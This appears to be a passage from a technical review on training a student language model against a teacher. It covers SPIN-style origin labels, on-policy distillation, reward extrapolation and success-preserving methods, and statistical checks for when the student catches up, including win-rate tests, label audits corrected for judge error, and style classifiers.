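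They also ran each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. Another full-DNO run, with the same margin but different scripts and a cap on training steps, scored 37.72 against GPT-4o after length control, more than six points below the 43.90 in the table, though the selection rule was nominally the same. Leaving out the pairs carried over from earlier rounds lowered the score by 9.92 points compared with a matched run, a larger reduction than the always-teacher rule caused against the same opponent. Because implementation details affect the scores this much, a single run per rule is modest evidence.

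GPT-4o was the teacher, the annotator, the judge and one of the opponents, so a bias toward its own style could have affected the scores. It isn't obvious which rule this would help, because the always-teacher rule trains the student to imitate GPT-4o's answers most directly, while the full rule trains it on judgments from the same model that later scores it.

The pair counts followed the same pattern. In the first round, the teacher won 25,093 pairs and the student 2,373. By the third, the teacher won 6,057 and the student 7,602. Tsai and colleagues warn that relaxing the margin and matching five student answers against one from the teacher both inflate the student's count. On AlpacaEval, the final student won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one. A second student, Mistral 7B, was still behind at the start of the third round, winning 2,581 pairs to the teacher's 6,268.

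### Two costs of one rule

The always-teacher rule marks some of the student's better answers as worse, and it prevents the student from learning from its own successes. Training only on confirmed teacher wins removes the first problem but leaves most of the second. We can estimate the effect of each problem by comparing this middle condition with the other two. The table shows the change in win rate, in percentage points.

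| Study and measure | Removing unconfirmed teacher wins | Adding the student's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Rosset and colleagues, raw | +3.08 | +5.76 |
| Rosset and colleagues, length-controlled | +5.43 | +0.98 |
| Tsai and colleagues, raw, against GPT-4o | −3.37 | +3.15 |
| Tsai and colleagues, length-controlled, against GPT-4o | +2.81 | +5.92 |
| Tsai and colleagues, raw, against GPT-4-0613 | −6.30 | +3.70 |
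| Tsai and colleagues, length-controlled, against GPT-4-0613 | +9.86 | +9.30 |

Adding the student's wins helped on every measure, though by less than a point on one. Removing unconfirmed teacher wins helped on four measures and hurt on two. The evidence that leaving out the student's wins hurts training is therefore more consistent than the evidence about wrong labels. However, the six rows come from only six training runs, and some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

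Both comparisons change more than one thing at once. Removing unconfirmed teacher wins also removes ties and narrow wins, and leaves far fewer pairs to train on. Adding the student's wins brings in pairs where one student answer beats another, as well as pairs where the student beats the teacher. Rosset and colleagues' three rounds had about 100,000 new pairs of the first kind and 56,000 of the second. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the student learning which of its own answers are best, which doesn't require it to beat the teacher.

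Tsai and colleagues also tried leaving out the teacher's answers. Training on judged pairs of the student's answers alone gave a length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o of 36.97 percent, slightly above the always-teacher rule's 35.17 percent but well below the full rule's 43.90 percent. By this measure, including the teacher's answers helped only when they could lose to the student's.

In another experiment, the always-teacher rule failed even though most of its labels should have been right. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the teacher for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 17 points lower on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. They trained the student with DPO for 18 passes over the data and tested it after each. When the teacher's answer was always labeled as better, even the best version scored 5.00 points below the starting student. When the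 student trained on pairs of its own answers, labeled by a judge, the best version gained 4.00 points. Supervised fine-tuning on the same teacher answers gained 2.45 points, so those answers could still help the student.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues blame irrelevant differences between the two texts. A teacher's answer may differ in length, structure or tone as well as having fewer mistakes, and DPO can lower its loss by learning any of these differences. So they had GPT-4-Turbo revise the student's answer while keeping most of it intact. They always labeled the revision as better, so the labels still depended only on who wrote the answer. The best gain with DPO was only 0.55 points. With a loss that explicitly raises the chosen answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's, the best gain was 7.65 points, the largest in the study. Labeling by origin can therefore work well when the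 teacher starts from the student's answer and changes mainly what needs fixing.

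## Does the same limit hold when a student copies the teacher's word probabilities?

In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the text, and at every position the teacher supplies its own probability for each possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. With enough training, the student still ends up matching the teacher, as it does in SPIN, though in some experiments it outperformed the teacher partway through training and then fell back.

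### The loss, token by token

The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, averaged over texts that the student writes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{te}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning beyond Teacher* that minimising this loss is a form of reinforcement learning in which each token earns the reward $\log\pi_{\text{te}}-\log\pi_\theta$. The reward is positive if the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does. The exact gradient also credits each token with the rewards of all later tokens, but developers usually drop these and use only the token's own reward.

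Some developers use the forward KL divergence instead, which swaps the two distributions at each position. Its gradient with respect to the student's score for a token is the student's probability minus the teacher's, so training lowers the score whenever the student's probability is higher.

Neither loss marks a whole answer as losing, and parts of the student's text can become more likely. But wherever the two models disagree, training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The reward is the same log density ratio that SPIN estimates from origin labels. Here the developer can compute it directly from the two models, but it still doesn't measure quality.

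### A teacher that has seen the solution

Extra information might seem to make the assumption safe. In on-policy self-distillation, teacher and student start as the same model, but the teacher's prompt also contains a reference solution. *VISTA* gives a formal condition for this to help. At some point in the student's text, let $P^S$ and $P^T$ be the student's and teacher's next-token distributions, and let $P^I$ be that of an ideal model that sees only the problem. Then define

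$$\Delta=\text{KL}(P^I\,\|\,P^T)-\text{KL}(P^I\,\|\,P^S)$$

If $\Delta$ is negative, the teacher is closer to the ideal than the student is. *VISTA* argues that moving the student toward the teacher can help only in that case, so standard self-distillation assumes that $\Delta$ is negative at every token.

A student can improve by moving toward a teacher that is farther from the ideal model than the student is. Suppose the ideal model picks a certain token with probability 0.5, the student with 0.4 and the teacher with 0.7. A small step toward the teacher improves the student, and training starts to do harm only when the student's probability passes 0.5. If the teacher is closer to the ideal than the student is, any blend of their two distributions is better than the student's own, because KL divergence is convex.

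Nobody can observe $P^I$ or, therefore, measure $\Delta$ during training. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Teacher?*, propose a more concrete ideal, the student's own distribution restricted to attempts that succeed. This distribution favours a reasoning step exactly when the step raises the chance of a correct answer. They show that a real teacher's signal equals this ideal signal plus two errors, one from misjudging the step and one from how the prompt presents the extra information. Together these errors can reverse the direction of an update. Their method changed the update's direction for 6 percent of tokens.

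*VISTA* illustrates the problem with an integral whose denominator the student has begun to simplify. After "We saw in the", the student writes "numerator that" and factorises correctly, while the teacher writes "reference solution that" and loses a term in its simplification. The teacher's text later corrects the algebra, so the phrase does the more lasting harm, because a student that learns it will cite a reference solution it doesn't have. In other examples, the teacher gives little probability to the first word of a solution that turns out to be correct.

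A teacher can even succeed every time without giving the student anything to learn. *PAST* (2026) proves this with a toy task in which an answer is a string of zeros and ones, and is correct if all the digits are the same. The student picks each digit at random. The teacher is given the last digit of the student's string and uses it for every digit, so its answer is always correct. But the student doesn't have that digit when it picks the earlier ones. Given only what the student can see, the teacher on average recommends zero and one equally often, which is how the student already picks.

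With real problems, the extra information helps mainly where the student is failing. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a test in which a 1.7-billion-parameter model continued unfinished solutions with the reference, as the teacher, and without it, as the student. From the start of a failed attempt, the teacher reached the right answer 77 percent of the time and the student 37 percent. From verified text, the teacher led by only 4 points, and by 2 points with a 4-billion-parameter model. But *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, cites experiments in which the extra information lowered scores by up to 17 percent in relative terms for models trained to reason at length.

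*VISTA* addresses this limit by training the teacher as well. The student's loss stays the same, but when an automatic checker accepts the student's final answer, training also moves the teacher's word probabilities toward the student's at the 16 or 32 positions where they differ most. Across three mathematics competitions, Qwen3 models trained this way had higher average scores than those trained with ordinary self-distillation, by 0.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 0.7 at 4 billion and 2.1 at 8 billion.

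These gains are small for tests of 30 problems each, and each score comes from the saved version of the model that did best on that test. For the largest model, the main results give a score of 73.9 on the AIME 2025 competition, but the highest score listed for any saved version is 71.9. With the lower figure, the gain would be 1.5 points.

The teacher's effect on the student seems to depend on which student answers the teacher learns from. With the largest model, the average was 64.8 with an unchanged teacher, 64.5 when the teacher learned only from rejected answers, 65.8 when it learned from every answer, and 66.9 when it learned from verified answers. About half of the gain from verified answers may therefore come simply from bringing the teacher closer to the student.

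### Past the teacher and back

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Teacher*, studied agents on tasks that take many turns: household chores in a text-based simulator (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and science experiments (ScienceWorld). One student was a small Gemma model, and its teacher was a 31-billion-parameter one. On ALFWorld, the teacher completed 68.9 percent of tasks. The student started at 16.5 percent, rose to 82.8 percent, and finished at 73.7 percent. In nine of eleven runs, including some that used other versions of on-policy distillation, the student similarly rose above the teacher and then declined.

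Zhong and colleagues attribute this to two effects, *repair* of the student's weak decisions and *erosion* of good decisions that the teacher would not have made. In one task, a Qwen student had to heat an apple and put it on a side table. Over 15 updates, its probability of choosing "go to microwave" rose from about 0.0001 to 0.87. Over the same period, the probability of "heat apple", a correct action the student already favored, fell from 0.82 to 0.58 because the teacher gave it only 0.076. The student could do the task after these updates because the repair took effect before the erosion was large enough to prevent it.

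Zhong and colleagues measured the two effects by rescoring a fixed set of actions every five updates and testing the student on 274 tasks. Near the Qwen student's peak, they selected actions that had led to success. The average probability of those the teacher supported rose from 0.80 to 0.89. For those the teacher strongly disfavoured, it fell from 0.36 to 0.12 within five updates.

Between updates 5 and 15, the student's gains in success rate added up to the equivalent of 188.7 tasks, and its losses to 7.3. After its overall success rate peaked at 86.1 percent, it gained another 85.7 tasks and lost 100.7. This net loss of 15 tasks lowered the rate to 80.7 percent.

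The students' success rates fell mostly on tasks that their teachers usually failed. At their peak, both students succeeded on 57.4 percent of these tasks. By the end, the Qwen student had fallen to 30.9 percent and the Gemma student to 38.8 percent. On tasks that the teachers usually completed, the students stayed close to their peak.

Zhong and colleagues also traced 25 tasks that the Qwen student completed at its peak but not at the end. For each, they found the action on the successful path whose probability had fallen most. The teacher disfavoured 92 percent of these actions. Their median fall was 41-fold, compared with 7-fold for tasks the student could still do. This comparison is more useful than the size of the fall alone, because picking the action that fell most guarantees a large fall.

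A simple model shows how a student can temporarily outperform the teacher it is copying. Suppose a task needs two correct decisions, and the teacher gets each right with probability 0.83, so it succeeds 69 percent of the time. The student starts with probability 0.99 on the first decision and 0.10 on the second. If training improves the second quickly and changes the first slowly, the student at some point has nearly 0.99 on the first and 0.83 on the second, and succeeds about 82 percent of the time. Further training lowers the first to 0.83 too, which brings the success rate back down to 69 percent. The distillation loss falls throughout, including during this decline.

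In this model, a student that is worse than the teacher at both decisions can't overshoot. This may explain why the results differ for single-answer mathematics. In *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), distilled students performed worse than their teacher, and the gap was larger for smaller students. A student's performance in a single attempt after distillation also fell short of what it could do in many attempts before distillation.

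Different kinds of task peak at different points in training, so no single stopping point is best for all of them. The Gemma student was best at examining objects under a lamp after 15 updates, at cleaning after 25, and at heating and cooling after 30. Zhong and colleagues instead protect individual actions, using a method called Success-Preserving On-Policy Distillation (SPOD). When an attempt succeeds, SPOD drops the teacher's signal for any action to which the teacher gives less probability than the student does. It also raises the student's probability of such an action if that probability is below 0.5. The table gives success rates in percent.

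| Student and task | Student at start | Teacher | Ordinary distillation, best | Ordinary distillation, final | SPOD, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ALFWorld | 11.6 | 80.0 | 86.1 | 80.7 | 91.0 |
| Qwen, WebShop | 7.9 | 34.1 | 44.0 | 38.0 | 50.3 |
| Qwen, ScienceWorld | 6.1 | 42.4 | 44.4 | 41.3 | 55.9 |
| Gemma, ALFWorld | 16.5 | 68.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 88.9 |
| Gemma, WebShop | 27.3 | 38.0 | 44.3 | 40.5 | 48.1 |
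| Gemma, ScienceWorld | 22.6 | 61.1 | 53.9 | 53.9 | 61.7 |

SPOD finished up to 15.2 points above ordinary distillation and up to 20.0 points above the teacher, both with Gemma on ALFWorld. It also beat the best version from ordinary distillation every time, even though Zhong and colleagues chose that version by its test score. SPOD's smallest margin over the teacher was 0.6 points, in the one setting where ordinary distillation never passed the teacher.

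Most of the improvement came from dropping the teacher's signal. Doing only that gave 87.8 percent for Qwen on ALFWorld and 87.0 for Gemma. Raising the probabilities without dropping the signal gave 84.5 and 72.6, because the two then had opposing effects. Ignoring the teacher throughout successful attempts did almost as well as dropping its signal selectively, with 87.5 and 86.3, so the main lesson seems to be that the teacher's signal shouldn't be applied to successful attempts.

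The teacher was still useful elsewhere. Reinforcement learning on the same success signal, with no teacher, averaged 60.3 percent across the three tasks for the Qwen student, compared with SPOD's 65.7. But SPOD needs a reliable check on success, and it also protects any useless actions in a successful attempt. The evidence covers two pairs of models, with three training runs for each SPOD result.

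### Does it matter whether the teacher is right?

Repair and erosion both depend on the student adopting the teacher's judgments. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, give reasons to doubt that this happens, at least in mathematics. On the tokens of the student's final answer, they counted a signal as noisy if the teacher lowered the probability of a correct answer or raised that of a wrong one. The share of noisy signals was 30.6 percent with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and 50.6 percent, no better than chance, with a 235-billion-parameter teacher.

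The larger teacher lowered the probability of nearly every answer, including 97.8 percent of the correct ones and 96.6 percent of the wrong ones. Ding and Zhang suggest that the more capable the teacher is, the less the student's text resembles what the teacher would write. The signal is therefore close to an origin label, since it reflects who wrote the text and hardly depends on whether the answer is correct.

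Yet students improved about equally when they trained on all solutions, only on those with noisy signals, or only on the rest. Ding and Zhang then removed the teacher and gave the same fixed penalty to each of the 20% of the student's tokens with the lowest probability. This matched on-policy distillation. Training collapsed when they replaced the penalty with a fixed reward.

*Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) reports a compatible result. Distillation from a teacher with additional post-training worked even on problems the teacher always failed. Distillation from a teacher trained by the same recipe as the student didn't work, even on problems the teacher always solved.

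The noise experiment is weaker evidence than it looks because it classifies a solution only by its final answer, and a "noisy" solution may still contain useful signals on thousands of other tokens. The fixed penalty is better evidence, but those tests used one student, Qwen3-1.7B, with its "thinking" mode off. Before further training, the model scored 13.4 percent on the 2024 AIME competition with the mode off and 46.6 percent with it on. Ding and Zhang's refined version of the penalty raised the score with the mode off to 48.9 percent. Much of the improvement may therefore come from recovering a way of reasoning that the model already had, which requires little of the teacher's knowledge.

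Ding and Zhang found meaningful gains from self-distillation only when thinking was off for the student and on for the teacher, which is how *VISTA* trained its models. The household tasks differ because the student had to learn actions it almost never tried.

### Which errors get through

A bad teacher can pass its mistakes on to a student. *ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving teachers a known fault. The task was to score eight items in a list, and the teachers learned to close the list one item early about a fifth of the time. The students almost never did this at first. After 42 training steps with forward KL, they did it 13 to 23 percentage points more often. With reverse KL, the increase was under 0.05 points.

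Li and colleagues trace the difference to the size of the gradient. Suppose the student picks an option with probability $p$ and the teacher with probability $q$, and there is one alternative. Per unit of learning rate, the student's log-odds for the option change at these speeds:

$$\text{reverse KL: } 2p(1-p)\big(\text{logit}\,q-\text{logit}\,p\big),\qquad \text{forward KL: } 2(q-p)$$

where $\text{logit}\,p=\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. Under reverse KL, an option that the student rarely picks gets almost no gradient, however often the teacher picks it. When Li and colleagues enlarged the reverse-KL gradient at the faulty decision to the size it has under forward KL, and changed nothing else, the error came through in every run of both model pairs they tried.

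The formula also suggests why reverse KL doesn't prevent erosion. The table compares the faulty decision with an invented one in which the student usually makes a good choice that the teacher rarely makes.

| Decision | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Speed, reverse KL | Speed, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error, rare in the student | 0.0007 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.4 |
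| Student's good choice, rare in the teacher | 0.8 | 0.1 | −1.15 | −1.4 |

Reverse KL slows the transfer of the new error about 50-fold but weakens the pull on the good choice by less than a fifth. The formula is only a rough guide, because in Li and colleagues' experiments it predicted the direction of change but not its speed. But it fits the results when Zhong and colleagues repeated the Qwen run on ALFWorld with reverse KL. The student again passed the teacher and declined, from 84.7 to 82.5 percent in one configuration and from 83.5 to 77.0 percent in another.

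The protection against new errors is also temporary. Both losses are lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, including its errors. When one student trained for five times as many steps, it picked up the error in three of eight reverse-KL runs. A student that already made the error in as few as 0.11 percent of its answers reached at least half the teacher's rate within the original 42 steps. Tests that took only the student's most likely answer often missed the error, so a developer would have to sample answers to find it.

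### Aiming past the teacher

If training ends at the teacher, a developer could try moving the target. Yang and colleagues start by adding a reference model to the ordinary loss in a way that cancels out. Minimising the loss then means maximising the reward $\log(\pi_{\text{te}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, minus a penalty of equal weight for drifting from the reference. They multiply the reward by a coefficient $\kappa$ (which they write as $\lambda$):

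$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\kappa\log\frac{\pi_{\text{te}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The best student is then

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{te}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{te}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\kappa-1}$$

When $\kappa$ is 1, the student should match the teacher. When $\kappa$ is larger, if the teacher picks a word more often than the reference model does, the student should pick it even more often than the teacher. Yang and colleagues call this reward extrapolation, or ExOPD.

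An exact round of SPIN has the same form, with the previous student as the reference and $1/\lambda$ as the coefficient. Yang and colleagues usually set the coefficient to 1.25, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 0.8 in SPIN. At that value, SPIN overshoots the teacher by a quarter of the distance from the previous student to the teacher. SPIN then uses the new student as its reference, so the next round moves back toward the teacher. ExOPD keeps its reference fixed, so its target stays beyond the teacher.

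In the main experiments, each teacher was the student itself after reinforcement learning on mathematics or code, and the original student was the reference. The direction from reference to teacher was therefore the change that reinforcement learning had produced, which made it unusually reliable. The table gives average scores for two sets of teachers, one of which trained for longer.

| Subject and teacher | Student at start | Teacher | Ordinary distillation | ExOPD |
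|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, shorter training | 15.4 | 46.0 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Mathematics, longer training | 15.4 | 51.9 | 51.7 | 52.2 |
| Code, shorter training | 52.4 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 62.1 |
| Code, longer training | 52.4 | 63.1 | 62.9 | 64.3 |

Ordinary distillation finished within about half a point of the teacher every time, which is good evidence for the limit. ExOPD beat the teacher by 2.0 points in mathematics and 0.9 in code. With the longer-trained teachers, the margin fell to 0.3 points in mathematics but rose to 1.2 in code. Some of extrapolation's gain in mathematics may be what the teacher would have gained from more reinforcement learning anyway, though another 100 steps raised the first teacher by only 0.9 points.

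A larger teacher is harder for a student to surpass. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher that scored 59.7 in mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter student reached 42.6 by ordinary distillation and 45.3 with ExOPD. The reference in this test was the original student, so the direction from the reference to the teacher also included differences between a large and a small model that are unrelated to skill. In a separate test with a smaller teacher, scores improved when Yang and colleagues used the teacher's version from before reinforcement learning as the reference.

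The direction is most clearly misleading when the reference is better than the teacher. In the earlier three-answer example, a $\kappa$ of 1.25 gives the weak student a target with a mean quality of 0.75, above the teacher's 0.70. The strong student starts at 0.875, but its target is 0.65, below the teacher, because extrapolation exaggerates the differences that make the teacher worse.

Even a better teacher has faults that extrapolation can exaggerate. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the teacher closed its list early in 19 percent of answers, and the student did so in 1.3 percent before training. Ordinary reverse-KL distillation raised the student's rate to about 21 percent, and distillation with a $\kappa$ of 1.4 raised it to 49 percent. The formula for the best student gives 43 percent for that $\kappa$.

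Some tokens are also unsuitable for extrapolation even when the teacher is right about them. Yang and colleagues found that a $\kappa$ of 1.5 could destabilise training, and suspect that the student was optimising for tokens with extreme ratios. *REOPD* (2026) gives the same explanation and limits extrapolation token by token, while leaving ordinary imitation in place. According to *SG-OPD* (2026), a large coefficient is especially risky early in training, when the student's text is so unlike the teacher's that the signal is mostly noise. *$D^2$-OPD* (2026) adds that changing the coefficient generally alters the target's direction as well as its distance from the teacher, so a developer can't use it to set the distance alone.

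Extrapolation also makes answers longer, so whether it appears to work can depend on the length limit. Li and colleagues repeated a shortened version of the mathematics experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter student. A larger $\kappa$ lowered accuracy when they cut answers off at about 16,000 tokens, the limit Yang and colleagues used, but raised it when they allowed 32,000.

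## How can one tell that the student has caught up?

DPO software usually logs an accuracy, the share of training pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher implicit reward. If a judge picked the chosen answers, this accuracy measures how well the student has learned the judge's preferences. But if the teacher's answer is always the chosen one, it measures how well the student separates the teacher's answers from its own earlier ones. It can then stay near 100 percent long after the student has caught up, because the two models' answers usually still differ in style even when they are equally good.

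In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to name which of five chat models had written an answer. It was right 97.1 percent of the time on answers it had not seen. With only two chat models to choose from, its accuracy was never below 97.2 percent, and neither figure depends on which model writes better.

A falling loss doesn't reliably show that the student has caught up. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on human-labelled pairs and had GPT-4 judge 500 of its answers at intervals during training. Early on, the model's win rate rose together with its ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gave the chosen answer the higher probability. Later the win rate fell, even though the ranking accuracy and the loss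 on test pairs kept improving. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that a model with a lower DPO loss can, in principle, have a lower win rate.

Ranking accuracy also differs from the accuracy in the log. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the student initially gives its own answer $e^{50}$ times the probability it gives the teacher's, which is plausible for answers of several hundred tokens. The log counts the pair as correct once the implicit reward gap exceeds zero, but by a theorem of Chen and colleagues, the student will not give the teacher's answer the higher probability until the loss on that pair falls from 0.69 to below 0.007.

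### Comparing fresh answers blind

The most direct test is to measure how often the student beats the teacher on prompts that were never in the training data. Both models write a new answer to each prompt, and a judge picks the better one without knowing which model wrote which.

Tsai and colleagues' final Llama student won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one. With the tie as half a win, the win rate is 388.5/805, or 48.3 percent. The standard error is

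$$\sqrt{\frac{0.483\times0.517}{805}}\approx0.0176$$

so the 95 percent interval runs from about 45 to 52 percent. Parity is not excluded, but neither is a student that wins only 45 percent of the time. A result that is "not significantly different from 50 percent" may just come from a small test.

The number of comparisons needed to tell a true win rate $w$ from one half, with a two-sided 5 percent test and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, is roughly

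$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5+0.84\sqrt{w(1-w)}}{0.5-w}\right)^2$$

This gives about 190 comparisons for a win rate of 40 percent, 780 for 45 percent and 4,900 for 48 percent. A developer who wants to examine types of prompt separately needs that many comparisons for each type. If only 80 of the 805 prompts ask for code, a student that wins 60 percent of those has a confidence interval of about 49 to 71 percent.

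Extra answers to the same prompt help less than extra prompts, because student answers compared with the same teacher answer tend to win or lose together. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, five answers to each of 805 prompts give 4,025 comparisons, but only about as much information as 1,340 independent ones.

Sampling settings also affect the comparison. Tsai and colleagues tested their student at a temperature of almost zero, where it gives close to its most likely answer every time, but sampled its training answers at 0.7. The 48.3 percent therefore describes answers that were less random than the student's answers in the training pairs. To find out whether origin labels are still right, a developer should test the student with the sampling settings used in training.

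This check is inexpensive. In each round, Tsai and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the answers to about 21,000 prompts. Judging 805 pairs in both orders takes 1,610 calls, about 8 percent of that number. A method that uses origin labels makes no rating calls, so the check would be a new expense, though a small one next to training.

### Auditing the labels

A developer can also take a random sample of the training pairs, remove the labels, and have a judge choose the better answer in each. The share of pairs on which the judge disagrees with the origin label, $d$, estimates how often the student's answer was better. This audit shows whether the labels in use are wrong, but held-out prompts are better for finding out whether the student has caught up in general, since it may have partly memorised the teacher's answers to the training prompts.

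The raw disagreement rate needs a correction, because the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge is right with probability $a$, whichever answer is better. It disagrees with the label either when the student's answer is better and it notices, or when the teacher's is better and it errs:

$$d=wa+(1-w)(1-a),\qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac{d-(1-a)}{2a-1}$$

If the judge is right 80 percent of the time and disagrees with 44 percent of the labels, then $w$ is (0.44 − 0.20)/0.60, or 0.40.

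Dividing by 0.6 also enlarges the sampling error. With 500 audited pairs, the standard error is 2.2 points for $d$ and 3.7 points for $w$. If the 80 percent was estimated from only 200 pairs with known answers, the 95 percent interval for $w$ is about 33 to 47 percent.

The formula is a special case of the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models as judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it. The general version lets the judge's accuracy depend on who deserves to win. If the judge is right with probability $q_1$ when the student's answer is better and $q_0$ when the teacher's is, then

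$$w=\frac{d+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

The denominator, called Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) explains that the variance of the corrected estimate grows as $1/J^2$, and recommends reporting $J$ before trusting any correction.

$J$ can also change with the model under test. Fiedler had two judges mark answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a set with known solutions. On biology questions, one judge, Mistral Large, had a $J$ of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B, with an interval that included zero. When he corrected both models' scores with one model's calibration, one comparison came out in the wrong direction with high confidence. A student changes every round, so a calibration from round one may not hold in round four. As the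 student improves, its answers also get closer in quality to the teacher's, which probably makes the judge less accurate when accuracy matters most.

### Tracking tasks with checkable answers

Mathematics problems, code with unit tests and simulated chores can be scored without a judge. If the teacher takes the same tests, a developer can see when the student overtakes the teacher. These tests are also the best way to catch a decline. Zhong and colleagues tested their agents every five updates and would otherwise have missed the agents' rise above the teacher and the fall that followed.

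Each kind of task needs its own performance curve. At its peak, Zhong and colleagues' Gemma student succeeded on 74.2 percent of the tasks that involve examining an object. It later succeeded on only 28.0 percent of them, while its results on heating and cooling tasks held up. In Rosset and colleagues' re-implementation of SPIN, a loss of almost 19 points on GSM8K hardly shows in the average over six tests, because scores rose by 11 points on TruthfulQA, 6 on the science test ARC-Challenge and 4 on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag.

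The success rate can also stay flat while the student changes. If 30 tasks go from failure to success between two checkpoints and 30 go the other way, the rate is the same, but the student has lost the ability to do 30 tasks. Logging gains and losses separately would reveal such changes.

Small dips in the success rate are often noise. With 274 tasks and a success rate near 80 percent, the standard error is about 2.4 points, so a rule that stops training at the first dip will often stop too early. If the developer instead picks the best of many checkpoints, the highest score is partly good luck, and the developer needs a second set of tasks to get a fair estimate.

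Results on checkable tasks may be weak evidence of how well the student does on other tasks. A student can catch up with the teacher in arithmetic and still be worse at giving advice. Some benchmarks don't test writing at all. Rosset and colleagues point out that the Open LLM Leaderboard scores multiple-choice questions by which option the model assigns the highest probability, which is not how their student learned to answer.

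### Training a classifier to tell them apart

A developer can check whether the student writes like the teacher by training a new classifier to tell the two models' answers apart and testing it on held-out prompts. The student's implicit reward is also a classifier of this kind, but it was trained on the same pairs it is scoring and may have memorised them.

If each writer supplies half of the answers, the best possible classifier has accuracy $(1+\text{TV})/2$, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. A real classifier can't do better, so high accuracy shows that the writers differ, but low accuracy may just mean that the classifier is weak.

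In the earlier three-answer example, the weak and strong students are equally far from the teacher, at a total variation distance of 0.30, so the best classifier is right 65 percent of the time for either student. But if ties count as half a win, the weak student beats the teacher 29 percent of the time and the strong student 65 percent.

Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model, about the size at which accuracy levelled off, and tested it on 1,000 more. It distinguished different sizes of the same Qwen model with 63 to 86 percent accuracy. For answers from one model with different sampling settings, accuracy was at most 59.6 percent, so a result just under 60 percent may reflect only a difference in temperature.

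Imitation can quickly remove most of the difference between two models. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama and a Gemma model on UltraChat, which also supplied the data for the original SPIN experiments, and the accuracy of telling the two apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 percent. This drop does not show that the two had become equally good at mathematics.

The classifier is most useful alongside a win rate, because together they distinguish the two ways this kind of training can fail.

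| Student win rate | Classifier accuracy | Likely situation |
|---|---|---|
| Well below 50% | High | The student is behind, and most origin labels are right |
| Well below 50% | Near 50% | The student has the teacher's style, and the classifier misses errors that the judge notices |
| Near 50% | High | The two are equally good but write differently, so training mostly replaces one style with the other |
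| Near 50% | Near 50% | The student is close to the target, where more training risks memorisation and overshooting |
| Above 50% | High | The target is too low |

### Watching the probability of the chosen answers

One warning sign is that the chosen and rejected answers both become less likely while the margin between them grows. The training software already computes these values, and Chen and colleagues cite several reports of DPO lowering both probabilities. When labels are based on origin, the chosen answer is always the teacher's, so this pattern means that training is failing to make the student imitate the teacher.

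It doesn't mean the student has caught up, since ordinary DPO with judged labels can have the same effect. It is a reason for a developer to check the step size and the loss.

A slow decline can also go unnoticed in SPIN's training logs, because the reference model changes every round. Suppose the log-probability of a typical chosen answer falls by 20 in each of four rounds. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the implicit reward in each round's log starts at 0 and ends at −2, and the total fall of 80 appears nowhere. Comparing the log-probabilities that the current and original models give to teacher answers outside the training set would reveal it. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens in the answer makes answers of different lengths comparable.

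### How judges go wrong

The correction for judge error shows that symmetric errors pull the disagreement rate toward one half but never across it, so a student that is behind still looks behind. Errors that favour one side are more serious because they can push the rate across one half.

If the teacher is also the judge, it may favor its own answers. It might be right 90 percent of the time when its own answer is better and 70 percent when the student's is, which averages 80 percent, as before. When the two models are equally good, this judge would disagree with 40 percent of the labels, and the symmetric formula would put the student's win rate at 33 percent. The student would have to win two thirds of comparisons before the judge picked each model equally often.

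Tsai and colleagues expected this kind of self-preference from GPT-4o, so they required a smaller margin for a student answer to beat the teacher's. But the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether a one-point lead for the teacher is due to bias or quality; that takes labels from someone else.

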